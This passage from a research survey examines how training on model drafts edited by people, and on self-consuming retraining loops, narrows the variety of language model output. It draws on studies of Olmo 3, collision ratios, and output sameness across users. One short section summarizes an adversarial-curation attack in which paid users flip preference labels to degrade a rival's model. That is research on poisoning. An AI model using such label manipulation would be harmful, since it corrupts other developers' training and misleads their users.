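In practice, ε is unlikely to stay constant. If it fell as edit effort did in Fanton and colleagues' loop, from 0.444 to 0.271, the settling point for couplets would move from 0.67 to 0.77. If ε keeps falling towards zero, the only settling point left is complete uniformity. For example, if ε starts at 0.4 and halves each round, the share of couplets rises from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.70, 0.79, 0.86 and 0.92 over five rounds. A constant ε of 0.4 would have kept it below 0.69.

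Even without selection, a shrinking ε can keep the model from ever matching its editors. With the same halving, the edits over all future rounds close only 61% of the gap between them, so the model that started at 80% couplets would stop at about 62%. If ε fell more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/t, the gap would eventually close, though it might take a very large number of rounds.

Editors also take ideas from the draft. Suppose that a share s of what they write simply follows it, in the way that Bhat and colleagues' participants expressed suggested ideas in their own words. Only the remaining 1 − s comes from their own distribution, so the effective value of ε is

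ε × (1 − s)

An editor who replaces 70% of the words but keeps the draft's form nine times out of ten has an effective ε of 0.07 for form, and the share of couplets settles at 0.93. If an editor changes only 20% of the text but ignores the draft when making those changes, the share settles at 0.82. Telling annotators to edit more will do little to preserve diversity if they only paraphrase more.

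The worst case is that months of correcting drafts gradually cause a lasting change in what the editors would write unaided. Then q moves towards the model and is no longer a fixed anchor. Without selection, the model and its editors converge somewhere between their starting points, but even a mild shared preference for couplets moves both towards writing only couplets. De Rooij and Biskjaer's evidence that the effects of AI use persist is only preliminary, so it isn't clear whether this would happen, or how fast.

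### Editing human text with a model

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, propose the reverse, having a model edit text that people wrote. When the model gives a token a probability above a threshold, it replaces that token with one drawn from its own distribution. It leaves the other tokens unchanged, so the words a model would be least likely to produce by itself stay in the text.

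Their proof uses linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, with d inputs, T data points and noise of variance σ². In an ordinary self-consuming loop, the test error after n rounds is

σ² × d / (T − d − 1) × n

and it grows for as long as the loop runs. With limited editing of the original data, it never exceeds

2 × σ² × d / (T − d − 1)

With σ² = 1, d = 100 and T = 1,101, the ordinary loop has an error of 1.0 after ten rounds, while limited editing keeps the error at or below 0.2. The editing has to be limited because replacing every data point in every round would be the same as the ordinary loop.

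Further training on the edited text gave modest gains. A model with 1 billion parameters averaged 40.9 on biomedical tests, compared with 38.8 after the same training on unedited text. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the averages were 56.5 and 56.0. These tests measure accuracy, so they show only that the edits did not reduce it.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether selection could repair synthetic text. Perplexity, which is low for predictable text, ranged from near 0 to over 100 in human writing but only from 0 to 14 in synthetic writing. Choosing the synthetic samples that most resembled human text did not remove the difference. This fits the equations above, in which selection can change the proportions of what a model writes but can't add anything it never writes.

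### Annotators who disagree

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, ask what happens when some of the people choosing have different aims. They imagine a company that pays users to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. If a share φ of the choices follows another reward, r̃, then for large K each answer's probability is multiplied by

(1 − φ) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r) + φ × e^r̃(x) / (average of e^r̃)

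The outcome depends on the covariance between the two rewards. If the covariance is positive, the majority's expected reward still rises to its maximum. If it is negative, that reward may oscillate or fall.

In Wei and Zhang's image experiments, users preferred some classes to others. An attack reversed 20% of the preference labels, chosen to have the greatest effect, and the model then produced mostly the classes users liked least. Reversing the same number at random did much less damage, though the results varied a lot between runs. Mixing in real data moved the classes back towards their real proportions, but not towards what users wanted. Wei and Zhang count this as a failed defence, but it is close to what someone worried about diversity would want.

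The formula also covers annotators who have no bad intentions but different tastes. Suppose that 60% of them prefer couplets and 40% prefer free verse, each by two to one. The loop now settles at 80% couplets and 20% free verse, and only the limericks, which nobody prefers, disappear. Free verse survives in this example only if its supporters make more than a third of the choices, so it would disappear if they made 20%.

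This protection depends on raters disagreeing consistently. Zhao and colleagues also model raters who differ, but their equations add separate noise to each candidate, so no rater favours free verse every time. The noise averages out, and without reference data the loop still converges on the answers with the highest average reward. Random carelessness among annotators would slow the narrowing without preventing it. Training annotators to a single standard, or dropping outliers as Nvidia's researchers did with reviews, could remove the consistent disagreement that preserves less popular answers.

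### Several models that feed one another

Drafts often come from a different model than the one being trained. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) treats the single-model loop as the special case of a network in which each model trains only on its own output. Zhang and colleagues study two models that train on mixtures of real data, their own output and each other's. The pair stabilizes if the share of real data is large enough. More human selection can then make a model less aligned with its own users' preferences, which doesn't happen in a single loop where selection follows the same preferences.

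The paper's worked example describes a caption-writing model by two numbers, and users care only about the first. Extra curated data raises the first number by 1 and lowers the second by 1, which looks like an improvement. But an image model learns from the captions, and the caption model adapts to the images in turn. Once the two models have fully adjusted to each other, each unit drop in the second number lowers the first by 1.5, so the first ends 0.5 below where it started. The example is weaker than it looks, because the interaction is so strong that retraining the models in rounds would move them away from this equilibrium.

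An experiment with two image models is better evidence. One model's curators preferred warm colours and the other's preferred cool ones. Each model trained on 8,000 pictures per round, half real and half curated. Zhang and colleagues then gave the warm model 2,000 more curated pictures per round. Its reward rose when no more than 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool model. Its reward fell in a setting with a larger share, because more of the extra pictures reflected the other group's taste.

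Something similar could happen to a developer who buys edited drafts from a supplier with a different style guide. The effect on diversity is less clear, because Zhang and colleagues measured reward. Conflicting preferences might preserve more styles, as they do among annotators, or produce a blend that suits nobody.

A developer who tests only one kind of prompt could also miss a change in how the model answers other kinds. In another experiment, one small language model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Their scores on their own tasks hardly changed, but their scores on each other's inputs improved.

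### Where real annotation departs from the equations

The most dramatic results describe an unlimited number of rounds, but Meta's pipeline for Llama 3 had six. Over six rounds, couplets would rise from 50% to 98% if e^r = 2, but only to 64% with a weaker preference of e^r = 1.1. The equations can give the direction of the drift but not its speed, because nobody has measured e^r for annotators choosing between forms of answer.

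The equations also assume that each new model reproduces its training data exactly. Wei and Zhang acknowledge that real training may not achieve this. An imperfect model might lose rare answers sooner than the equations predict, or keep some answers from pre-training that the selected data no longer contains.

The equations also simplify by keeping the reward fixed. Annotators get new guidelines, and they may tire of a style after seeing it hundreds of times. If couplets became less appealing as they became more common, they would stop spreading without intervention. But annotators see only a few drafts at a time, and the reward in the equations likewise depends on each answer alone.

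Finally, the theory treats each prompt separately. Zhao and colleagues note that their results hold for the distribution of answers to any single prompt, provided the loop keeps reusing that prompt. Demonstration datasets seldom repeat a prompt, so a model must generalise from the couplets annotators chose for one poem to the poems, toasts and birthday messages it writes later. The equations leave out how far a preference spreads this way, which depends on the model.

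## Do narrow demonstrations make a narrow model? Olmo 3 and fine-tuning on human answers

The retraining equations assume that a model learns the mix of answers in its training data exactly. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how closely language models do this. Karouzos and colleagues followed the Olmo 3 models through post-training and found that SFT removed more variety when the answers came from only two models. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) trained models on answers from people, and the models' variety rose towards the human level where it had been too low and fell towards it where it had been too high. Both results suggest that a model takes on the variety of its demonstrations, but neither study used drafts that people had edited.

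### Three routes from one base model

Olmo 3 suits this kind of study because its developers released the training data and a saved version of the model after every stage. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 of these versions, each with about 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other 12 came from it by three routes:

- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its SFT data was about 2.3 million examples written by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
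- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples had no written reasoning and came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO. The base model went straight to reinforcement learning, where it earned rewards for its own answers and never saw a demonstration.

The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing. They removed the written reasoning and measured the mean embedding distance between the final answers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained, averaged over the tasks.

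| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | 93% |

Think lost 62% of its variety during SFT, and the later stages changed little. Instruct had lost 38% by the end of SFT and lost another 23 percentage points in DPO. Both finished with roughly a third of the base model's variety. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model contained about 3.4 distinct ones on average, compared with about 1.8 for either finished assistant.

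The RL-Zero models kept the base model's variety, at 93%, partly because training had changed them so little. They never became good assistants. They solved 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A language model rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

Sampling settings don't explain the losses in diversity. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. The base model was even more varied at the recommended settings, so the comparison slightly understates how much diversity post-training removed.

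### More varied words, less varied stories

As meaning narrowed, wording often became more varied, most of all in story writing. From the base model to Think, the mean embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20, but their expectation-adjusted distinct score rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Some of that rise comes from the low temperature, which made the base model repeat itself. At the recommended settings, the base model's distinct score was 0.36, still less than half of Think's. On GSM8K and two of the three programming tasks, Think's wording became less varied.

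On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety, one of the steepest losses. But the 16 answers still contradicted one another almost as often as the base model's did, according to a classifier that compares pairs of sentences. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several points of view or just inconsistency.

They also tested whether reasoning first was making Think's answers alike, by forcing it to skip the reasoning. They report that this recovered no variety on any task and conclude that training had built the narrowness into the model's weights. Their detailed scores support this for 12 of the tasks but not for the three summarization tasks. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became much worse, so some of the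 recovered variety probably came from bad writing.

### Wrong answers and lost alternatives

Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance between all 16 answers (D_a) and between only the correct ones (D_c) to tell whether a model had lost errors or correct alternatives. If D_a falls and D_c stays the same, the model has lost only errors. If both fall by the same amount, it has lost correct alternatives.

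HumanEval and IFEval are close to these two extremes. HumanEval consists of short programming problems, and IFEval consists of instructions with rules that a program can check, such as a length limit.

| | All answers (D_a) | Correct answers (D_c) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, base model | 0.411 | 0.123 |
| HumanEval, final Instruct | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| IFEval, base model | 0.349 | 0.333 |
| IFEval, final Think | 0.196 | 0.187 |

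On HumanEval, D_c fell only a tenth as much as D_a, so nearly all of the lost variety was among incorrect answers. On IFEval, the two fell by almost the same amount, so the model lost good alternatives.

The researchers put the share of genuine narrowing at 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for MBPP (a second set of programming problems), and under 10% for HumanEval. These figures are rough, since the average distances in their appendix imply about 65% for MBPP in the final Think model, and 95% for IFEval. The HumanEval comparison is also weak because the base model solved so few of the problems that its D_c rests on a small and probably easy selection.

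So correct answers do seem to become somewhat less varied on most of these tasks. The split is still unknown for stories and contested topics because they have no answer key.

### How much of the difference comes from the data?

Instruct's SFT started from Think after Think's own SFT, not from the base model. Think's SFT had already removed 62% of the variety. The second round of SFT, on the Instruct data, widened the model, raising the remaining variety from 38% to 62%. The figures after SFT are therefore not a clean comparison between Think's two sources and Instruct's broader mix.

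That is arguably better evidence for the influence of data than the comparison the table seems to offer. SFT can't be inherently narrowing if training on other answers makes a model more varied. Errors don't fully explain the added variety. The model did get worse at some tasks, with accuracy on GSM8K falling from 92% to 73%, and more errors mean more variety. But its correct answers also became more varied (D_c rose from 0.060 to 0.098).

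The number of sources may not explain the recovery. The Instruct data also left out the reasoning and added examples of calling software tools, and three of its named sources came from one company, OpenAI. The recovery also did not extend to every task. After SFT, Instruct was narrower than Think on IFEval and on WildBench, a collection of real users' requests that is the closest of the 15 tasks to everyday use of an assistant.

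The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), shows that one of Think's two teachers, QwQ-32B, wrote more than three-quarters of the examples, including most of the mathematics and code. The other, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the answers to general chat and safety prompts. For most kinds of request, Think therefore learned from a single model, much as it would if annotators corrected one model's drafts.

*Olmo 3* also reports that many of the mathematics and programming prompts had up to 16 different answers. Think's variety on the mathematics tasks still fell by about half or more during SFT. Collecting many answers from one teacher exposes the trained model only to that teacher's range of answers.

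### The same prompts answered by people and by models

Schaffelder ran a more controlled test using Dolly, a dataset of about 15,000 prompts with answers written by people. Schaffelder had language models answer the same prompts, then trained two Llama 3.1 models on answers from a single source, from four models or from people. In the single-source versions below, each model was trained on its own answers.

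The main measure was the perplexity of the new model's answers under the original model.

| Fine-tuning answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| The model's own | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models of similar size | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training each model on its own answers made it slightly more predictable. Adding answers from three other models reversed the effect, but only human answers moved the models far from their earlier behavior. The gap between the last two rows suggests that, for model-seeded editing, drafts from several models are a poor substitute for text that people write themselves.

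Perplexity measures how far a model has moved from its previous behavior, which is not quite the same as how much its answers differ from one another. The human answers were also only about a third as long as the models' answers, and short answers in a different style could raise perplexity without adding new ideas.

### The collision ratio

A base model isn't necessarily the right standard for how varied an assistant should be. Its range may include a lot of nonsense, and an assistant could be narrower than its base model and still as varied as people are. Skobelev and colleagues therefore compare a model with the population whose answers it is supposed to imitate.

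Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. If p(a) is the share of answer a, then

C(p) = Σ p(a)²

In the invented case of human poets who write 50% couplets, 30% limericks and 20% free verse, two poets choose the same form with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. For the model that writes the three forms 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, the probability is 0.665. Dividing the model's figure by the human one gives the collision ratio:

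R = C(model) / C(people) = 0.665 / 0.38 = 1.75

A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as the people. If the ratio is above 1, the model is too narrow, which researchers call mode collapse. If it is below 1, the model is too varied, or over-dispersed. The inverse of the collision probability is another measure of the effective number of answers, here 2.6 forms for the poets and 1.5 for the model. Long texts almost never match exactly, so the researchers use the average similarity between two answers instead of the chance of a match.

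### Why a fine-tuned model can miss in either direction

Suppose that a developer repeats the same fine-tuning many times, with a new sample of demonstrations each time. Let q be the distribution that a run produces, and let b be the bias, the difference between the average q and the human distribution p. The expected ratio is then

E[R] = 1 + (variance of q + Σ b² + 2 Σ p × b) / C(p)

The first term, variance, measures how much the runs differ from one another. It always makes models look narrower. Suppose half the runs produce 70% couplets, 20% limericks and 10% free verse, and the other half produce 30%, 40% and 30%. Their average mix exactly matches the human one, but their average collision probability is 0.44 instead of 0.38. Each model has picked up accidents of its own small sample, which on average makes models repeat themselves more.

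The second term, squared bias, can't be negative either. The third, which Skobelev and colleagues call target–bias alignment, can have either sign. It is positive when the model overproduces answers that are common among people. For the model that overproduces couplets, the squared bias of 0.135 and the alignment of 0.15 account for the whole gap of 0.285.

A model that has learned nothing and writes each form a third of the time writes fewer couplets than the poets do, so its alignment is negative (−0.093) and outweighs its squared bias (0.047). Its ratio is 0.88, so its output is more varied than the poets'. SFT on a limited sample can therefore leave a model's ratio above or below 1.

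To test the formula, the researchers created two artificial languages with known probabilities and trained 10,000 small models on each. Some models were too broad, but most were too narrow. In one language, models trained on 500 examples had a collision probability about 4.5 times the correct one, mainly because the runs differed so much from one another.

### A limit on the gap

With more data the gap has to close, provided that the model really does get closer to the human distribution. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

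|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

where the KL divergence runs from the human answers to the model, the same quantity that SFT reduces. The proof is short. A collision probability is an average over pairs of answers, so it can't differ between people and model by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between them. The divergence for pairs is twice that for single answers, so the factors cancel.

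For the poems, the divergence is 0.25, so the bound is its square root, 0.50, which is above the actual gap of 0.285. The bound is much weaker for long answers because the divergence adds up over the tokens. If the divergence averages only 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer has a total divergence of 2 and a bound of 1.4, which is uninformative because a collision probability can't exceed 1. The theorem shows where training leads in the limit but gives little idea of how close a real assistant has come to that limit.

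### Surveys and programs

The survey experiment used answers from the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person by details such as age, sex, region and education, then asked a survey question with lettered options. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They measured how often two answers from a model were the same, and compared this with how often two real respondents from the same group agreed.

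Before fine-tuning, three of the models were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, already had ratios close to 1. A small amount of training raised its ratio on the General Social Survey from 0.99 to as much as 2.22 before the ratio came back down. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys, and with the full data they were within about 2%.

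A model could match the ratio by spreading its choices as widely as people do and still prefer different options from them. The researchers checked for this and found that the models' answer distributions had also moved much closer to the respondents'. Calibration also improved for respondents whose answers were not used in training.

For longer answers, they used CodeNet, a collection of solutions to programming problems, and trained the same four models on Python programs that passed the tests. To compare two programs, they stripped out names and formatting and counted the changes needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. The median ratios below cover the same problems before and after training.

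| | Before | After | Valid programs before | Valid programs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.04 | 0.97 | 95% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.64 | 0.97 | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.74 | 0.92 | 43% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.84 | 1.00 | 14% | 90% |

Gemma 3 became more varied and both Qwen models became less varied, while Gemma 2's ratio was already close to 1. The evidence that ratios fall toward 1 from above is stronger than the evidence that they rise toward it from below, because only valid Python counted and most of the Qwen models' early output was invalid. Their starting ratios therefore describe an unusual subset of what they wrote. The 4B model reasoned before answering by default, which probably explains much of the invalid output.

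### Does ordinary SFT narrow a model anyway?

Other researchers blame SFT itself. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that several models produced a narrower range of text after SFT. Some of these models had only been pre-trained before, so earlier preference training can't explain the whole result. They attribute the loss to the model neglecting patterns that are rare in a small dataset and forgetting some of what it had learned earlier. Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, likewise write that standard SFT often causes mode collapse. Both papers propose changes to the training objective.

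The disagreement with Skobelev and colleagues is smaller than it sounds. Klypa and Cherednichenko mainly ask whether a model has become narrower than it was before SFT, which can happen even if it matches its demonstrations perfectly. Their main training set was Alpaca, whose text came from a language model and was already quite repetitive. The early narrowing of Qwen3.5-2B also fits their account of small datasets. The survey results show that enough varied human data can remove the problem without a change to the objective.

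The practical difficulty is the amount of data. The surveys supplied between 1.5 and 4.7 million training examples, with many people giving single-letter answers to each question. A demonstration dataset usually has one long answer per prompt, and the results on survey letters and contest programs don't show how well a model learns variety from such data.

### From human answers to edited drafts

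If a model takes on the variety of its demonstrations, then a model trained on edited drafts will become about as varied as the edited drafts. Suppose the model that favors couplets writes drafts that are 80% couplets, 15% limericks and 5% free verse, and editors change enough of them to make the finished set 70% couplets, 20% limericks and 10% free verse. The edited set has a collision probability of 0.54, which gives an effective 1.9 forms, compared with 1.5 for the drafts and 2.6 for the poets.

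A model trained well on this set would become more varied than the drafting model but remain less varied than people. Editing the drafts was better than training on them unedited, but the edited poems had about 30% fewer effective forms than handwritten ones.

Better training can't remove that loss of diversity. If the divergence from the edited set to the new model is 0.01, the bound implies that the model's collision probability is between 0.44 and 0.64. Even at 0.44, the model repeats itself more than the poets do. Raising the temperature doesn't reliably fix this either, because Skobelev and colleagues show that temperature applied to whole answers never changes their ranking by probability. If people mostly preferred free verse and the edited data mostly contained couplets, couplets would stay the most common form at every temperature.

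All of this assumes that edited answers, taken together, are less varied than what the same people would have written themselves, which neither study tested. Think's demonstrations were closer to unedited drafts, while the surveys and CodeNet used answers that people gave without seeing a model's draft. Edited answers fall somewhere between the two, and where they fall probably differs for wording, ideas and form. Measuring this would take several independently edited answers and several handwritten ones for each prompt, but *Beemo* has only one of each.

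Later training could also hide the effect. Think and Instruct differed quite a bit in variety after SFT but were nearly the same at the end. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data affected when the models became narrow more than how narrow they ended up. Skobelev and colleagues give a reason to expect this. The target distribution in preference training need not match the human one, so some of the gap can remain however much data a developer collects. A developer could pay for varied handwritten demonstrations and then lose most of the benefit in DPO.

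No one has yet trained the same model on each of three versions of a dataset: handwritten answers, model drafts, and those drafts after editing. Occhipinti and colleagues compared model drafts with edited drafts on Italian dialogues, with mixed results, and Schaffelder compared handwritten answers with model drafts. We therefore don't know how much diversity is lost when training data is written by editing drafts, or how much of that loss would remain in a finished assistant.

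## Does the narrowing harm an assistant?

Less variety doesn't necessarily make an assistant worse. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol wants the same answer every time, but when a program attempts a hard problem sixteen times, the attempts need to differ. Nobody appears to have directly compared models trained on handwritten answers, model drafts and edited drafts. Two experiments have tested parts of this comparison, and neither found much harm.

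### The nearest experiments to a full trial

Occhipinti and colleagues, whose experiment had no handwritten set, also asked crowd workers to rate 600 dialogues by their trained models. On a five-point scale of how likely a machine was to have written the text, models trained on edited dialogues scored 0.10 to 0.15 lower than those trained on unedited ones at all three model sizes. Editing had lowered the score of the ChatGPT-generated training dialogues by 0.42, so only a quarter to a third of that improvement carried over to the models' own writing. Ratings for understandability hardly changed. Part of the benefit may come from discarding bad drafts, because 17% of the unedited training set consisted of dialogues that the editors had deleted.

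In *Models in the Loop* (2021), Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues compared handwritten and model-assisted data. They randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about Wikipedia passages either on their own or with a model's suggestions, which workers could accept, change or reject. They then trained the same question-answering model separately on 2,000 questions from each group.

| | Written alone | With suggestions |
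|---|---|---|
| Median time per question | 57.2 seconds | 37.5 seconds |
| Score on standard questions | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Average score on three sets of questions written to defeat models | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| Score on questions from other datasets | 52.0 | 53.6 |

Workers saved about a third of their time, and the trained model did about as well. But the workers requested fewer than one suggestion per question on average, so some "assisted" questions probably contain no model text. The trained model also just selects a phrase from a passage, so it has no writing style that could become monotonous.

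A full trial could borrow its design from translation research. *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022) had 18 professionals translate the same English documents, either from scratch or by correcting machine output, and recorded their edits, keystrokes and pauses. In a trial for assistants, annotators would write some answers from scratch and edit model drafts for others, in random order, with several people answering each prompt each way. Researchers would then train separate copies of one base model on the human-written answers, the drafts and the edited drafts, with answer lengths matched. They would need to repeat each run and test the models both before and after preference training. A pilot could use *Beemo*, which has one answer of each kind per prompt.

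### Many attempts at one problem

The evidence of harm is strongest for systems that draw many answers and need only one to work. Researchers evaluate these systems with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose model A has a 90% chance per attempt of solving each problem in half of a set and never solves the rest, while model B has a 30% chance per attempt on every problem. Model A scores higher with one attempt, 45% to 30%, but with eight attempts model B scores higher, 94% to 50%.

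Reinforcement learning also needs variety. In common versions, a model attempts a problem several times and learns from how each attempt's reward differs from the group's average. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem. Eight copies of one attempt always earn the same reward, whereas eight independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, all succeed or all fail less than 1% of the time. *Towards Robust Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) describes this issue in a model that reasons about images. The model's developers therefore considered both single-attempt accuracy and success over many attempts when choosing which SFT version to train further.

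Chen and colleagues argue that the diversity lost in SFT severely limits this later exploration. *PriFT* (2026) provides a test by applying the same reinforcement learning to models fine-tuned in different ways. Its method, which uses the pre-trained model's probabilities to guide SFT, preserved more variety than methods that reweight the training text during training. After reinforcement learning, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model fine-tuned with this method solved 67.2% of problems within 16 attempts, 5.7 percentage points more than with the best rival method, and its average accuracy was 3.7 points higher. For an 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose by 5.0 points, but the share of problems solved within 16 attempts only matched the best rival.

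Klypa and Cherednichenko likewise found that a training objective that preserves more diversity made a correct mathematical solution more likely to appear. They did not test the effect on later reinforcement learning.

These experiments changed how models learned and did not vary who wrote the demonstrations. The new methods often improved single-attempt accuracy too, so variety may explain only part of the gain. Chen and colleagues report that encouraging variety everywhere in an answer lowers accuracy, because some points in a solution leave little room for alternatives. An edited dataset should preserve different ways to solve a problem, and editors can easily lose these if they correct the arithmetic in every draft but keep its method.

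Agents that carry out tasks in several steps may also need alternatives in case their usual approach fails. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, give the example of an agent that has learned to buy a laptop charger only through one brand's page. If that page is blocked, the agent has no other plan.

To train agents with more than one plan, researchers returned to decision points in successful runs and had a larger model try other actions there. They then trained a small model to keep several of the actions that led to success. In two simulated worlds and an online shop, this model solved more tasks, by more distinct routes, than models trained with the other methods they tested. It also recovered most often after they replaced one of its actions.

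Some of that improvement came from better training data rather than from variety. The same branching data raised an ordinary DPO agent's success by 8 points in one world, but had a mixed effect on the variety of its routes there.

### Sameness across users

A user who asks for one slogan may be happy with it and never learn that thousands of others received something similar. To measure such similarity, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended queries based on real chatbot conversations. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

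Some of the overlap was word for word. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about wealth and success, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise iPhone cases. A company selling phone cases would have reason to mind if its competitors used the same text.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) agrees that models favor certain answers but argues that the similarity scores exaggerate the problem. The original paper used pairs of answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Those pairs have a similarity of only about 0.11, so almost any two relevant answers to one prompt would look alike by comparison.

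Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also had similarity scores above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-prompt pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That rate is still two to three times as high, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question.

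Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from crowd workers but did not use it, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

In a sample from 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time included a river, so two users picked at random would both get one about 65% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, though. The most effective changes to the prompt, such as asking the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Users who know to ask for something unusual can therefore avoid some of the sameness.

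The co-writing experiments show that this sameness carries over into people's own work. Whether it makes that work less valuable depends on the task. Nobody loses anything if everyone with insomnia hears that a cool bedroom helps, but if every applicant for a job opens the cover letter in the same way, the opening stops helping any of them.

### Contested questions and collective reasoning

Answers can be similar without leaving out viewpoints. Ten answers that each explain the arguments for and against a wealth tax would look very similar, but every reader would see both sides. If each answer gave only one side, the set could look more diverse, but each reader would miss the other side. Guidelines that require editors to add missing arguments could therefore make answers both more alike and more informative.

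Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) make the broadest claim of harm in an opinion article, *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They argue that groups reason well partly because their members differ in language, perspective and ways of thinking. Language models favor patterns common in their training data, which overrepresents English-speaking and wealthier populations. As people come to rely on the same few models, they may start to write and reason in similar ways, and their text may then be used to train later models.

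Asking a model to speak for another group does not reliably restore the missing perspectives. Sourati and colleagues cite an example in which a model, answering as a person with impaired vision, began its answer about immigration by saying that it might not be able to see the border. They also worry that step-by-step prompting encourages explicit, linear reasoning over more intuitive approaches.

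A standard formula shows how a group could get worse even if an assistant made every member more accurate. Suppose that N people estimate a number without systematic bias. Each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The error of the group's average then has variance

σ² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ]

If 100 people make independent errors, each with a variance of 1, the variance of the group's average is 0.01. Suppose an assistant reduces each person's variance to 0.2 but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.9. Each person is more accurate, but the variance of the group's average rises to 0.18 because everyone tends to make the same mistake.

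The numbers are invented, and it isn't clear that real groups behave this way. Sourati and colleagues review studies from several fields but do not experimentally test whether groups that share an assistant make worse decisions. They acknowledge that too much variety can make coordination harder. A standard written style can reduce prejudice against speakers of nonstandard dialects and makes personal traits harder to infer from someone's writing.

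Direct evidence on lost viewpoints is mixed. In Abdulhai and colleagues' essay experiment, heavy AI users took neutral positions more often, though self-selection may partly explain this. Olmo 3's answers on contested topics, however, kept contradicting one another.

### Faults that survive editing

Editing should remove a draft's faults before a model learns them. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested whether people could remove a model's style from texts where their own style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apology letters. The 81 participants wrote some texts alone. For others, they edited a draft that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote from details they supplied.

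Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the edited texts stayed closer to the model's style. They were less alike than unedited model text (standardized difference of 0.69) but much more alike than the texts people wrote alone (1.42). On average, a person's edited text was closer in style to other people's edited texts than to their own unassisted writing. Participants still felt that the edited versions represented their style.

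This is some of the most direct evidence that edited drafts are more uniform than text written from scratch, although it concerns style rather than ideas. Annotators aren't trying to sound like themselves, so they would probably keep more of the model's style.

Serious errors can also survive editing. In *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024), experts marked the errors in English–German translations before and after professional editing. When editors corrected output from one of the best machine systems, the share of passages without errors rose from 33.5% to 45.7%, but the number of major errors fell by only 4.3%. With a weaker system, major errors fell by 41.3%. Serious errors may be harder to notice in fluent text, though editors may also have introduced new ones.

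Human writers also make mistakes. The edited output of the better system received 2.98 error points per passage, compared with 3.79 for a new set of professional translations and 2.80 for an existing set. Editing was also cheaper, at an assumed 60% of the cost of translating from scratch. The editors changed 68% of the machine's passages but only 35% of the new human translations, although the latter had more major errors. Liu and colleagues suggest that the machine's mistakes were easier to spot because they were less familiar.

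How often the same error recurs in training data matters as much as the total number of errors. Different writers make different mistakes, but a drafting model may make the same one in hundreds of answers. The next model learns the mistake from any copies that editors miss. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) makes the related point that people may improve a draft only partly, and that fine-tuning on the edited version can then teach a model to give mediocre answers.

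### Where one reliable answer is better

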